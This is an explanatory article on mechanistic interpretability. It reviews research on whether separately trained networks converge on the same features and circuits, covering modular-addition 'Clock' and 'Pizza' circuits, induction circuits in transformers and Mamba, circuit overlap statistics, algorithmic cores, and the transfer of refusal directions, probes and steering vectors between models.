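The bound guarantees a margin, but it is not the minimum number of frequencies needed to solve the task. Networks can use a single frequency, although for *n* = 59 the correct answer would then lead by less than 0.006. The formula leaves out the Pizza's factor, so pairs nearly opposite at several frequencies would have a smaller margin than it gives.

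In the experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*, in MLPs and in both kinds of transformer. The exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings, which learn all the frequencies, about *n*/2 of them. Adding either a layer or trained embeddings reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

### A disc or a torus

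We can't tell from approximate cosets whether a network adds angles or vectors. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues studied this by looking at the phases in each cluster.

Suppose the two phases of every neuron in a cluster are equal. With θ = 2πfa/n for the angle of *a* and η for the angle of *b*, a neuron with phase φ has the preactivation

(cos θ + cos η) cos φ − (sin θ + sin η) sin φ

The terms in brackets are the two coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum. The cluster's preactivations depend only on these two numbers, however many neurons it has. If we plot these coordinates for all input pairs, the points fill a disc.

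If the phases are not equal, the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* no longer have to appear as sums, so the cluster's preactivations depend on four numbers, cos θ, sin θ, cos η and sin η. These combine a circle for *a* with a circle for *b*, which gives a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. With *n* = 12 and *f* = 1, the pairs (0, 6) and (3, 9) are both at the centre of the disc. On the torus they are at (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), so the network can distinguish them.

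The theorem states that, under some conditions on how the phases are distributed, a cluster of simple neurons almost surely forms either a disc or a torus. Under these conditions, the Clock's circle can't occur in the first hidden layer. This follows almost directly from the definition of a simple neuron, which adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and never multiplies them. Experiments have to determine whether trained networks with attention have simple neurons.

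Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples, one of the Clock and one of the Pizza. In the cluster they plotted from each network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the preactivations. The cluster from the supposed Clock therefore formed a disc, as in a Pizza.

They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, according to their appendix: the two transformers, an MLP that adds the embeddings of *a* and *b*, and an MLP that places them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most strongly. A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly at *a* = *b*. They compared the architectures' distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The two transformers differed by only 0.02 to 0.03, though this was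 statistically significant, and each differed from the side-by-side MLP by 0.17 to 0.21.

A further test counted the holes in the shapes that clusters form, using 100 seeds for each model. A disc has no hole, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. In the first layer, both transformers and the adding MLP mostly had discs, while the side-by-side MLP had a torus. In later layers, all four models moved towards the circle on which the answers lie.

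### How the phases affect the scores

If the transformers with learned attention have discs in the first layer, why did Zhong and colleagues measure scores for them that look more like a Clock's?

Part of the answer may be that the phases aren't exactly equal. A simple neuron's preactivation is

2 cos((w(a − b) + φL − φR)/2) × cos((w(a + b) + φL + φR)/2)

If the phases are equal, the first cosine is zero for opposite numbers, so every neuron in the cluster is inactive for the same pairs. If the phases differ by 180 degrees, the neuron is inactive when *a* = *b*. In a cluster with many different phase gaps, some neurons therefore respond to each pair.

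*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that this is enough. If the two phases are independent and random, a ReLU network of such neurons gives the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. We can see how by giving each neuron the output weight cos(wc + φL + φR) and averaging the scores over all phases:

Equal phases: 0.21 × |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

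Independent phases: 0.14 × cos(w(a + b − c))

Apart from the constants, the first line is the Pizza's score and the second is the Clock's. The same kind of neuron can therefore produce either pattern, and a Clock-like score doesn't prove that the network multiplied anything before the hidden layer. A single frequency can also work for all pairs without angle addition if the phases vary enough.

This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who argue that Zhong and colleagues' two measures mainly detect whether the phases are equal. In their own networks, the adding MLP and the side-by-side MLP were near opposite extremes on both measures, and the transformers with learned attention were spread widely in between.

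### Is the unification a finding?

The approximate cosets are largely a more abstract description. By definition, they can be runs of almost any length, and a cosine is always positive on such a run. Any network made of simple neurons therefore fits the description, whether it later adds angles or vectors. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is a template that allows different implementations, including the Clock and the Pizza. Finding that two networks both fit the description supports weak universality, but it doesn't establish that they have the same circuit.

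The description could have been wrong, since the neurons might not have followed single waves, or the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to *n*, as it does in the simplest MLPs. McCracken and colleagues suggest that approximate cosets could describe both modular addition and the shuffles that Stander and colleagues studied. They tested only modular addition, so this remains a conjecture for the groups in between.

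The disc in the supposed Clock network is a stronger finding, because attention could have multiplied the embeddings before the hidden layer and produced a circle, but it mostly didn't. The claim that the side-by-side MLP uses "the same algorithm" is less convincing. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues include it because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. But at any one frequency, the embeddings of *a* and *b* already form a torus, and *any* linear first layer produces a projection of it. The difference in shape also affects later layers, since a disc loses information about opposite numbers that a torus keeps.

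Some differences also remain between the transformers. The discrepancy between constant and learned attention was 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, a value the paper's table labels "very strong", and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contained a second wave that depends directly on *a* + *b*, so attention does a small amount of the multiplication that the Clock requires.

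The two sides also define the algorithms differently. Zhong and colleagues identify a Pizza by how its scores depend on *a* − *b*, and explicitly not by the computation that produces them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identify it by the shape of the first hidden layer. A network can therefore have a Pizza's disc-shaped first hidden layer but scores closer to a Clock's. Most plausibly, the Clock and the Pizza are two ends of a range, and trained transformers start near the Pizza end and differ in how far their phases and attention move them away from it.

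If one network uses frequency 12 and another uses 17, they have different features by Chughtai and colleagues' standard. But for a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers turns either frequency into the other, so this difference is about as arbitrary as the order of the neurons. Networks can also differ in how many frequencies they use and how those frequencies are spaced relative to each other, in ways that no relabelling removes. For a composite modulus, relabelling can't always turn one frequency into another. With *n* = 66, the response of a neuron with frequency 11 depends only on the input's remainder modulo 6, while a neuron with frequency 5 responds differently to all 66 numbers, apart from mirror images.

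### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

No direct reply to the two 2025 papers seems to have appeared. The closest is *Grokking Can Be Steered* by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026). They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, meaning different ways of calculating and applying weight changes. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later answers new questions correctly. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same periodic computation, and none produced the Pizza.

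This doesn't contradict the discs in the transformers. Sager and colleagues' networks receive *a* and *b* side by side, with separate weights for each, so nothing favors equal phases. The MLPs that formed a torus also received their inputs side by side, so their two phases could differ too.

The circuits did differ in size. To measure this, Sager and colleagues took the strength *sⱼ* of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons:

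(s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

Four neurons with strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as 2²/2 = 2 effective neurons. With the standard optimizer Adam, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256, and about 84 neurons had almost no influence. The effective number varied little between seeds.

Sager and colleagues then rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron's signal was the same size. The effective number rose to about 254, while accuracy on new pairs fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The network still did the same computation but spread it over nearly the whole layer. When they applied the rescaling to a network that had already learned the task with Adam, its circuit spread out too, which shows that the smaller circuit wasn't the only stable solution.

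The size of the circuit affected how well networks withstood damage and how fast they learned a new task. The spread-out networks kept more of their accuracy when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had barely used for addition.

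## Do language models form the same circuits across layers?

Separately trained language models often form circuits that carry out the same algorithm. The best-documented example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Researchers have found it in transformers of many sizes, and have found a closely related circuit in Mamba, a model without attention heads. It is much harder to tell whether two models' circuits have the same parts with the same connections, because even within one model, repeated searches for the circuit behind a task give different connections.

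### The induction circuit

The two heads that continued "Dursley" in the earlier example form an induction circuit. Suppose a text consists of the five tokens "Mira", "Voss", "sang", "." and "Mira". The first head, called a previous-token head, records at position 2 that the token before "Voss" was "Mira". The second, called an induction head, uses this record at position 5 to find "Voss" and raise its score as the next token.

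If the match at position 2 scores 3 and the other four positions score 0, position 2 receives e³/(e³ + 4), or 83%, of the head's attention. The first head has to write its record before the second can use it, so a transformer with one layer can't have this circuit. The circuit doesn't store particular pairs of words, so it works for names that never occurred in training.

In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* presented the main evidence that the circuit recurs, from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. It defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict them. Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have memorised the sequence.

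Early in training, models of every size with more than one layer abruptly formed induction heads and, at the same time, became much better at using earlier text, measured as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Changes to the architecture that affected when the heads could form also changed when the improvement occurred. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced the ability to use earlier text.

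For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Induction heads are also defined only by their behaviour, because the weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyse. A head can therefore count as an induction head even if nobody has identified the circuit that produces its behaviour. The 2022 evidence is strong that heads with this behaviour occur in transformers of many sizes, but it is strong for the two-head circuit only in small transformers.

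Researchers have also compared circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model has to complete a text like "Then Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Tigges and colleagues, who followed this circuit through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm remained stable, although the individual components that carried it out changed.

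### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

All of these models are transformers, so they might form similar circuits only because they have similar parts. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, therefore compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. A Mamba layer has no attention heads. It keeps a state, which is a running summary of the text so far, and updates it at every token:

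hᵢ = Fₐ(cᵢ) hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the state after token *i*, and cᵢ is the layer's input after a short convolution that mixes the current position with the three before it. Fₐ determines how much of the old state to keep, and F_b determines what to add to it.

The two models are otherwise easy to compare because they use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia latent to the Mamba latent, in any layer, whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

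To estimate the chance level for almost 590,000 candidates, Wang and colleagues used random SAEs that were equally sparse. They also compared Pythia with a version trained from another seed, and with itself using a second set of SAEs:

| What Wang and colleagues compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia latents with random SAEs | below 0.2 |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba neurons | 0.291 |
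| Pythia latents with Mamba latents | 0.681 |
| Pythia latents with those of another Pythia seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia latents with those of a second set of SAEs | 0.806 |

By this measure, Pythia's features are almost as similar to Mamba's as to those of another Pythia trained with a different seed. Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowers the average score by 0.044 more than changing the seed alone. Retraining only the SAEs leaves the average 0.194 below a perfect score, so the seed dependence of SAEs accounts for more of the mismatch than the architecture does. For over 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the other Pythia.

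The features also appear in a similar order. A latent from layer *l* of Pythia usually has its best match near layer 2*l* of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity between the two architectures was even higher, at 0.792. The averages were lower between Pythia and RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, at 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

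The averages combine very different kinds of latents. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and latents with correlations close to 1 typically respond to a single token. Complex latents mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when they and their matches seemed to represent the same thing. For example, a Pythia latent that responded to titles and types of works had a correlation of about 0.36 with a Mamba latent that responded to words for books, videos and events. Most latents that scored below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

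Wang and colleagues confirmed this pattern by having GPT-4o rate the latents for complexity and consistency, but its ratings agreed only loosely with those of human experts. The researchers could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. A low correlation might mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that it has the feature but activates it most strongly on different examples. The high average is therefore good evidence that the models share simple features, but weaker evidence that they share complex ones.

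### Induction without attention heads

Mamba can also continue repeated text. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on an altered text and lets the change spread only along chosen paths. In the example with Mira Voss, we could replace "Voss" with "Lind" and run the model on both texts. If we copy the state of one layer from the altered run into the original run and the score for "Voss" falls, that state carried the information that "Voss" followed "Mira".

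Wang and colleagues did this for every layer, using random sequences in which the two occurrences of the repeated token were 8 to 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points, compared with at most about 2 points for any other layer.

They then found that the information enters this state at the token after "Voss", which is "sang" in the example. Replacing the layer's convolved input there lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at "Mira" or "Voss" had almost no effect. Replacing what the convolution received from either of these positions also caused large drops. So the convolution combines "Mira" and "Voss" at "sang", and the state carries the pair forward to the second "Mira", where it is retrieved.

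This is the same algorithm as in a transformer. Both models store a token together with the one before it, and later use the earlier token to look up the one that followed. In Mamba, however, a convolution replaces the previous-token head, and the state replaces the induction head's attention. A transformer also needs heads in two layers, whereas layer 17 of Mamba both combines the tokens and stores the pair, so the central part of Mamba's circuit lies within one layer.

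The delay of one token is another difference. The convolution could combine the pair at "Voss" itself, and Wang and colleagues don't know why it doesn't. They saw the same delay in the IOI task, where information about a name enters the state one token after the name. They traced these circuits only in the small Mamba model, and described how they compare with the transformer's without measuring the similarity numerically. The result is a good example of weak universality because the same algorithm appears in both models, but in parts that don't directly correspond.

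### Agreement in two languages

A model can also reuse a circuit for several languages. For subject-verb agreement, it has to choose "are" after "the keys" and "is" after "the key". According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in 2024 that Gemma 2B uses consistent circuits for this in English and Spanish. These circuits include a direction for singular or plural that doesn't depend on the language.

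This is sharing within one model, not convergence between models. English and Spanish pass through the same weights, so using one direction for both languages saves space, and training can reward the model for doing so. Two separately trained models can't share weights, and neither benefits from resembling the other. Another model could have separate circuits for the two languages, or a shared one that works differently from Gemma's. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also extracted only one circuit per language, so we can't tell from their study how much the circuit would vary if they repeated the search.

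### How much do two circuits overlap?

That variation matters for any comparison between models. If one model has many possible circuits for a task, a difference between the circuits found in two models may say nothing about the models. Researchers usually measure how similar two circuits are by their edge overlap, or Jaccard index. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of edges in the two circuits, it is

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

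which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Suppose the first circuit has edges *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the second has *c*, *d* and *e*. They share two of five edges, so J = 2/5 = 0.4.

The index also depends on the sizes of the circuits. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 40, J is only 0.25, although the two are compatible. To apply the index to two models, we would first have to match their heads.

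*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits vary within one model. A typical circuit search scores each edge by replacing the activation it carries with the one it would carry on an altered prompt, then measuring how much the output changes. The search averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients instead of testing each edge.

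The scores vary considerably between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its average, and the standard deviation of the gradient estimate was often larger than its own average. Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new data sets at random from the same prompts, allowing repeats, and used each to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the circuits was 0.56. For IOI, it was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, but only 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version.

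Both high and low overlaps can be misleading. The circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small overlapped perfectly, but with the standard settings each circuit was a single edge. In the two Llama models, the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 69% of prompts, compared with 11% in GPT-2 small. Circuits that fail to reproduce a model's behaviour don't explain it, so the low overlaps in the Llama models are weak evidence that they have several mechanisms.

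The circuit found also depends on the search settings. On a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama. Their errors were almost the same, at 20% and 19%, but they shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The highest overlap possible for circuits of these sizes is 10/28, or 0.36.

For the same task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and obtained 330 circuits:

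| How often the edge appeared | Number of edges |
|---|---|
| In at least one circuit | 464 of 32,491 |
| In at least 10% of circuits | 231 |
| In at least 30% of circuits | 94 |
| In over 80% of circuits | 7 |

The last number is uncertain, because the paper's list of the most frequent edges contains only four above 80%. Either way, very few edges appear in nearly every circuit. But every search left out the same 98.6% of edges, so the circuits are far from arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues stress that the instability doesn't prove that a model has several valid circuits, since some of it could come from too few prompts or from the approximate scores. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if resampled circuits have an average overlap of at least 0.8.

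### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for multiple circuits that solve the same task. Their method trains a switch for every edge and rewards a small set of edges that still solves the task. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit must solve the task with the contributions of all other edges set to zero.

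Chen and colleagues found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both were correct on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. The circuits therefore share about twice as many edges as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. On the other benchmark tasks, the overlaps were between 5% and 11%.

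Part of the explanation may be simple arithmetic. Suppose four edges add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the score of the correct name, and a total of 5 is enough for the model to choose that name. The first and last edges are sufficient, and so are the middle two, although the pairs share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that such coincidences must occur in large networks because the number of possible edge sets grows quickly. In this example, however, the intact model adds all four contributions and reaches 10. We could describe the model as having two circuits or one mechanism with more edges than necessary.

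Chen and colleagues favour the first description and argue that such circuits are already active when the model runs normally, but one of their measurements makes this less clear. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, so the second circuit doesn't simply take over when the first is removed. Either it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

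The number of circuits also depends on how much of the behaviour they have to reproduce, and a stricter standard rules out many of the alternatives. Chen and colleagues searched for IOI circuits with another method, Edge Pruning. When they judged the circuits only on choosing between two names, which is an easy standard, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34.

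### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues repeated their search 20 times and found that only 11 edges appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence against a common core, but each circuit had fewer than 3% of the model's edges, so if the edges were chosen independently, we wouldn't expect even one to appear in all 20. These 11 edges alone were also over 90% accurate. The circuits seem to share a small core, while many of their other edges seem to be interchangeable.

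They then reduced the 11 edges to a chain of three, which was still 86.7% accurate. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in the second-to-last layer, then to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so removing another should make little further difference.

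When Chen and colleagues forbade all three edges, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They succeeded once they split the prompts by the order of the names, with the text about Brandon and Mark in one group and the same text beginning with "Mark and Brandon" in the other. The three edges therefore seem to matter because they work for both orders. Whether they are indispensable depends on whether we count IOI as one task or two.

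### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with an induction task. A model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The rule is always the same, but the words vary in frequency, with four bands from rare to common and a mixed condition. The researchers ran three circuit searches per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

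Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Repeated searches in the same band found circuits that differed almost as much as circuits from different bands, so this gap is only weak evidence that the models use different circuits for rare and common words.

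To find out whether the differences have a function, Bayat Makou and colleagues separated the edges that occur in all five conditions from those that occur in only one. They added the edges specific to one band to the shared ones and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same band

Suppose the edges found only for rare words raise accuracy on rare words from 40% to 60%, and accuracy on the other conditions from 40% to 58% on average. The transfer efficiency is then 18/20, or 90%. It would be far lower if these edges were specialised for rare words. The actual values ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so the "rare-word" edges help with common words nearly as much. The edges specific to one band solved none of the prompts by themselves.

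The edges shared by *all* conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model. A core shared by *most* conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. The previous-token heads and induction heads belonged almost entirely to the universal part. So the known mechanism stays the same, while the edges that vary mostly belong to other attention heads that help in a general way.

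This negative result is convincing only if the test could have found a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the test detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the test could still have missed advantages of one or two percentage points, or specialisation inside a single attention head. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement, with subjects of different frequency, showed the same overall pattern.

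They also show that a common way of testing circuits can hide these differences. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains at least one of them. This can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Two circuits with different edges but the same components would then look identical.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* share an author, Jingcheng Niu, and their measurements are compatible. Both find that many sets of edges can support a task, but they draw different conclusions from this. The evidence for a single mechanism is stronger for copying, the task Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, because they compared what the edges do as well as which edges the search selected. Nobody seems to have run the same transfer test on circuits that a search has deliberately made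 different.

A difference between two models' circuits is informative only if it is larger than the differences between circuits found by repeated searches within each model, so one circuit from each model is not enough. Comparing what the circuits do avoids having to match edges between the models.

### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, avoids edges altogether. He looks for a small subspace of a layer's activations that contains everything the task needs, and calls it an algorithmic core. The method needs two tables. H contains the layer's activations for many inputs, with each neuron's average subtracted. J records how much the outputs relevant to the task would change if each activation changed slightly. The method combines them as

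HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which sorts the patterns in the combined table by strength. Schiffman keeps the strongest *r* patterns and uses Hᵀ to convert them into directions in the layer. The core includes a direction only if the activations vary along it and the output responds to that variation.

The distance network is a simple case. Its output C responds equally to neurons A and B, so if both vary equally, the core is the single direction (1, 1). If the activations are (0, 3), the part inside the core is (1.5, 1.5), and C still receives 3. The part outside is (−1.5, 1.5), from which C receives 0. The core is therefore sufficient, because C can do without the rest, and necessary, because C loses the answer without it. Schiffman runs the same two tests on trained models. (For simplicity, this example leaves out the subtraction of averages.)

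He first trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a sequence of four symbols, in which each symbol's probability depends only on the previous symbol. Each model had a 64-dimensional layer with a three-dimensional core. Keeping only the core preserved accuracy, and removing the core reduced accuracy to chance. The three cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but their canonical correlations were around 0.99.

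That correlation is less surprising than it seems. A core for this task needs only one point for each of the four symbols, and canonical correlation can't distinguish between most arrangements of four points in three dimensions, a weakness that Kornblith and colleagues pointed out. The ablations are better evidence because they show that each model depends on only a few dimensions.

In transformers trained on addition modulo 53, the core appeared when the models began to answer new questions correctly. Adding 1 rotated the activations within the core at several frequencies, which varied between seeds. With further training under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and used nearly all 26 possible frequencies. The penalty depends on squared weights, so spreading a computation across more frequencies reduces it. One frequency of strength 1 gives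 a penalty of 1² = 1, while four of strength 0.25 give a total of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

The number of dimensions *sufficient* for the task stayed about the same, while the number Schiffman had to remove to reduce accuracy to chance increased greatly. This is one way a model can contain several circuits for the same task. If a few frequencies are enough and the model has 26, two circuits can each work without sharing any frequencies, though in this case we know they are copies of one algorithm.

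Schiffman also applied the method to six language models, including GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In each, the core for subject-verb agreement had only one dimension. Removing it made agreement worse, and flipping it made the models prefer singular verbs for plural subjects and vice versa, even in freely generated text. This similarity is between separately trained models, unlike the direction that English and Spanish share in Gemma.

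However, the method makes a single dimension likely, because it measures the output as one number, the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". If the later layers respond approximately linearly to changes, only one direction can affect that number. The effect on generated text is more informative, because it shows that the models use this direction beyond the test prompts. But it doesn't show how each model works out whether the subject is singular or plural, which could involve quite different circuits.

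The IOI result comes closer to showing a shared circuit. Schiffman reports that all six models pass the computation through two cores at different sites, and that a linear map between the two cores transfers from one model family to another. The reported similarity therefore includes the connection between two steps as well as the representation at each step. However, Schiffman fitted the map to the activations, so it describes how the second core depends on the first but does not identify the heads and weights that connect them.

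## What would convergence change for people who interpret models?

If models converge, researchers can reuse what they learn about one model when they study the next, though how much depends on what the models share. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers moved directions from one model to another, and this often worked for concepts such as refusal and sentiment. Deception matters more to safety auditors, but in the closest test so far, the transferred directions had no clear effect beyond that of random ones.

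### What each kind of convergence would allow

If two models share features, researchers can reuse one model's labels in the other. For example, if they know that a latent in model A responds to medical text and they match it to a latent in model B, they can give B's latent the same label without studying it from scratch.

If the models also arrange their features in the same way, researchers can use features they have matched to locate one they haven't. Suppose A represents joy as (1, 0) and grief as (0, 1), while B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). B's layout is A's rotated by 90 degrees, so if relief is at (0.8, 0.6) in A, we should look for it at (−0.6, 0.8) in B. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. Lan and colleagues point out that their hypothesis of similar feature spaces would justify moving steering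 vectors between models in the same way.

A shared algorithm would tell an investigator what to look for, but not where. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models that write code, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, he wrote prompts that use it and prompts in which its keyword appears in another role, for instance in a comment. He then measured what share of the neurons active on every prompt of the first kind did not respond to the keyword alone. (Wilam calls such a within-layer group a circuit.)

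The two models were moderately similar in which constructs have many neurons of their own, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. However, the share of such neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, so someone using Qwen as a guide would start looking in the wrong layers of DeepSeek. Part of this difference could come from the method, because Wilam counted a neuron as active if its activation was above 0.5 or below -0.5, and this cut-off may be stricter in one model.

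### The hope of a periodic table

The most ambitious hope is for a periodic table of features, which researchers would compile once and use for every new model. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer to the models people use, but if it doesn't, researchers should concentrate on automated methods that can interpret those models directly.

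Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on reorderings of five objects, which have exactly six non-trivial representations. Someone with a table of these representations would know which six circuits to test for, but would still have to test every new network, because the circuits a network learns vary with the random seed. They concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand how others behave.

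Mathematics provides no such list for language models. Researchers would have to compile one from SAE latents, which also vary with the random seed.

### Moving a refusal direction

Many chat models refuse harmful requests, and adding a single direction to their activations can make them refuse harmless ones too. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model's direction works in another. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

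The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. To move it, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then compared the moved direction with the second model's own:

recovery = (effect of the moved direction − no intervention) / (effect of the model's own direction − no intervention)

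For example, if a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 80% of them with its own direction and 60% with the moved one, the recovery is 60/80, or 75%.

They also moved two probes, which are directions that detect something instead of changing it. One picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other distinguishes positive from negative film reviews. The results depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map:

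| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal (recovery) | Answers, ARC test (recovery) | Answers, TruthfulQA test (recovery) | Sentiment (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts typical of the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| None (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

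A negative recovery means that the probe chose worse answers than the model did without it. For sentiment, guessing would score 50%, and the models' own probes averaged 89.5%.

For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102% recovery. After that, model family and size made little difference. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model achieved 101% recovery in a 70-billion-parameter one.

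Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to low coverage. A map can be fitted only along directions in which its training prompts vary. Suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4) in the first model, but the activations for the prompts differ only in the first coordinate. Because the fitting method favors small weights, it sends the second coordinate to zero, and only (3, 0) reaches the other model. The coverage score is the length of the part that gets through divided by the original length, here 3/5 = 0.6. Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery rose and fell with this score.

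Prompts on the right topic aren't enough for good coverage. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%. The answer probe takes a question followed by a possible answer, but none of the 5,400 prompts contained an answer.

The 54% is better evidence of convergence than the 102%. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts directly captures where the second model represents each kind. As long as both models separate the two kinds, the map can move the refusal direction even if the models arrange most other things differently. Armstrong and colleagues also note that one could build the second model's refusal direction from the same prompts, so moving it saves little work. The moved probes are more useful because the researchers needed to know which answers were correct only for the first model.

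### Detecting a concept and changing it

Probes and steering vectors need different maps to transfer from one network to another. Suppose network B represents the same two features as network A, but the first one twice as strongly. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B. A probe that sums A's two coordinates has weights of (1, 1), which become (0.5, 1) in B because the first coordinate is twice as large there.

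Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors between models, using the appropriate map for each, and compared how well they transferred. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in one Llama, one Qwen and one Gemma model, and fitted the maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences. They measured how often a probe scored a text with the concept higher than a text without it, where guessing gives 50%. Moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Moved steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, the steering vector kept less than the probe did.

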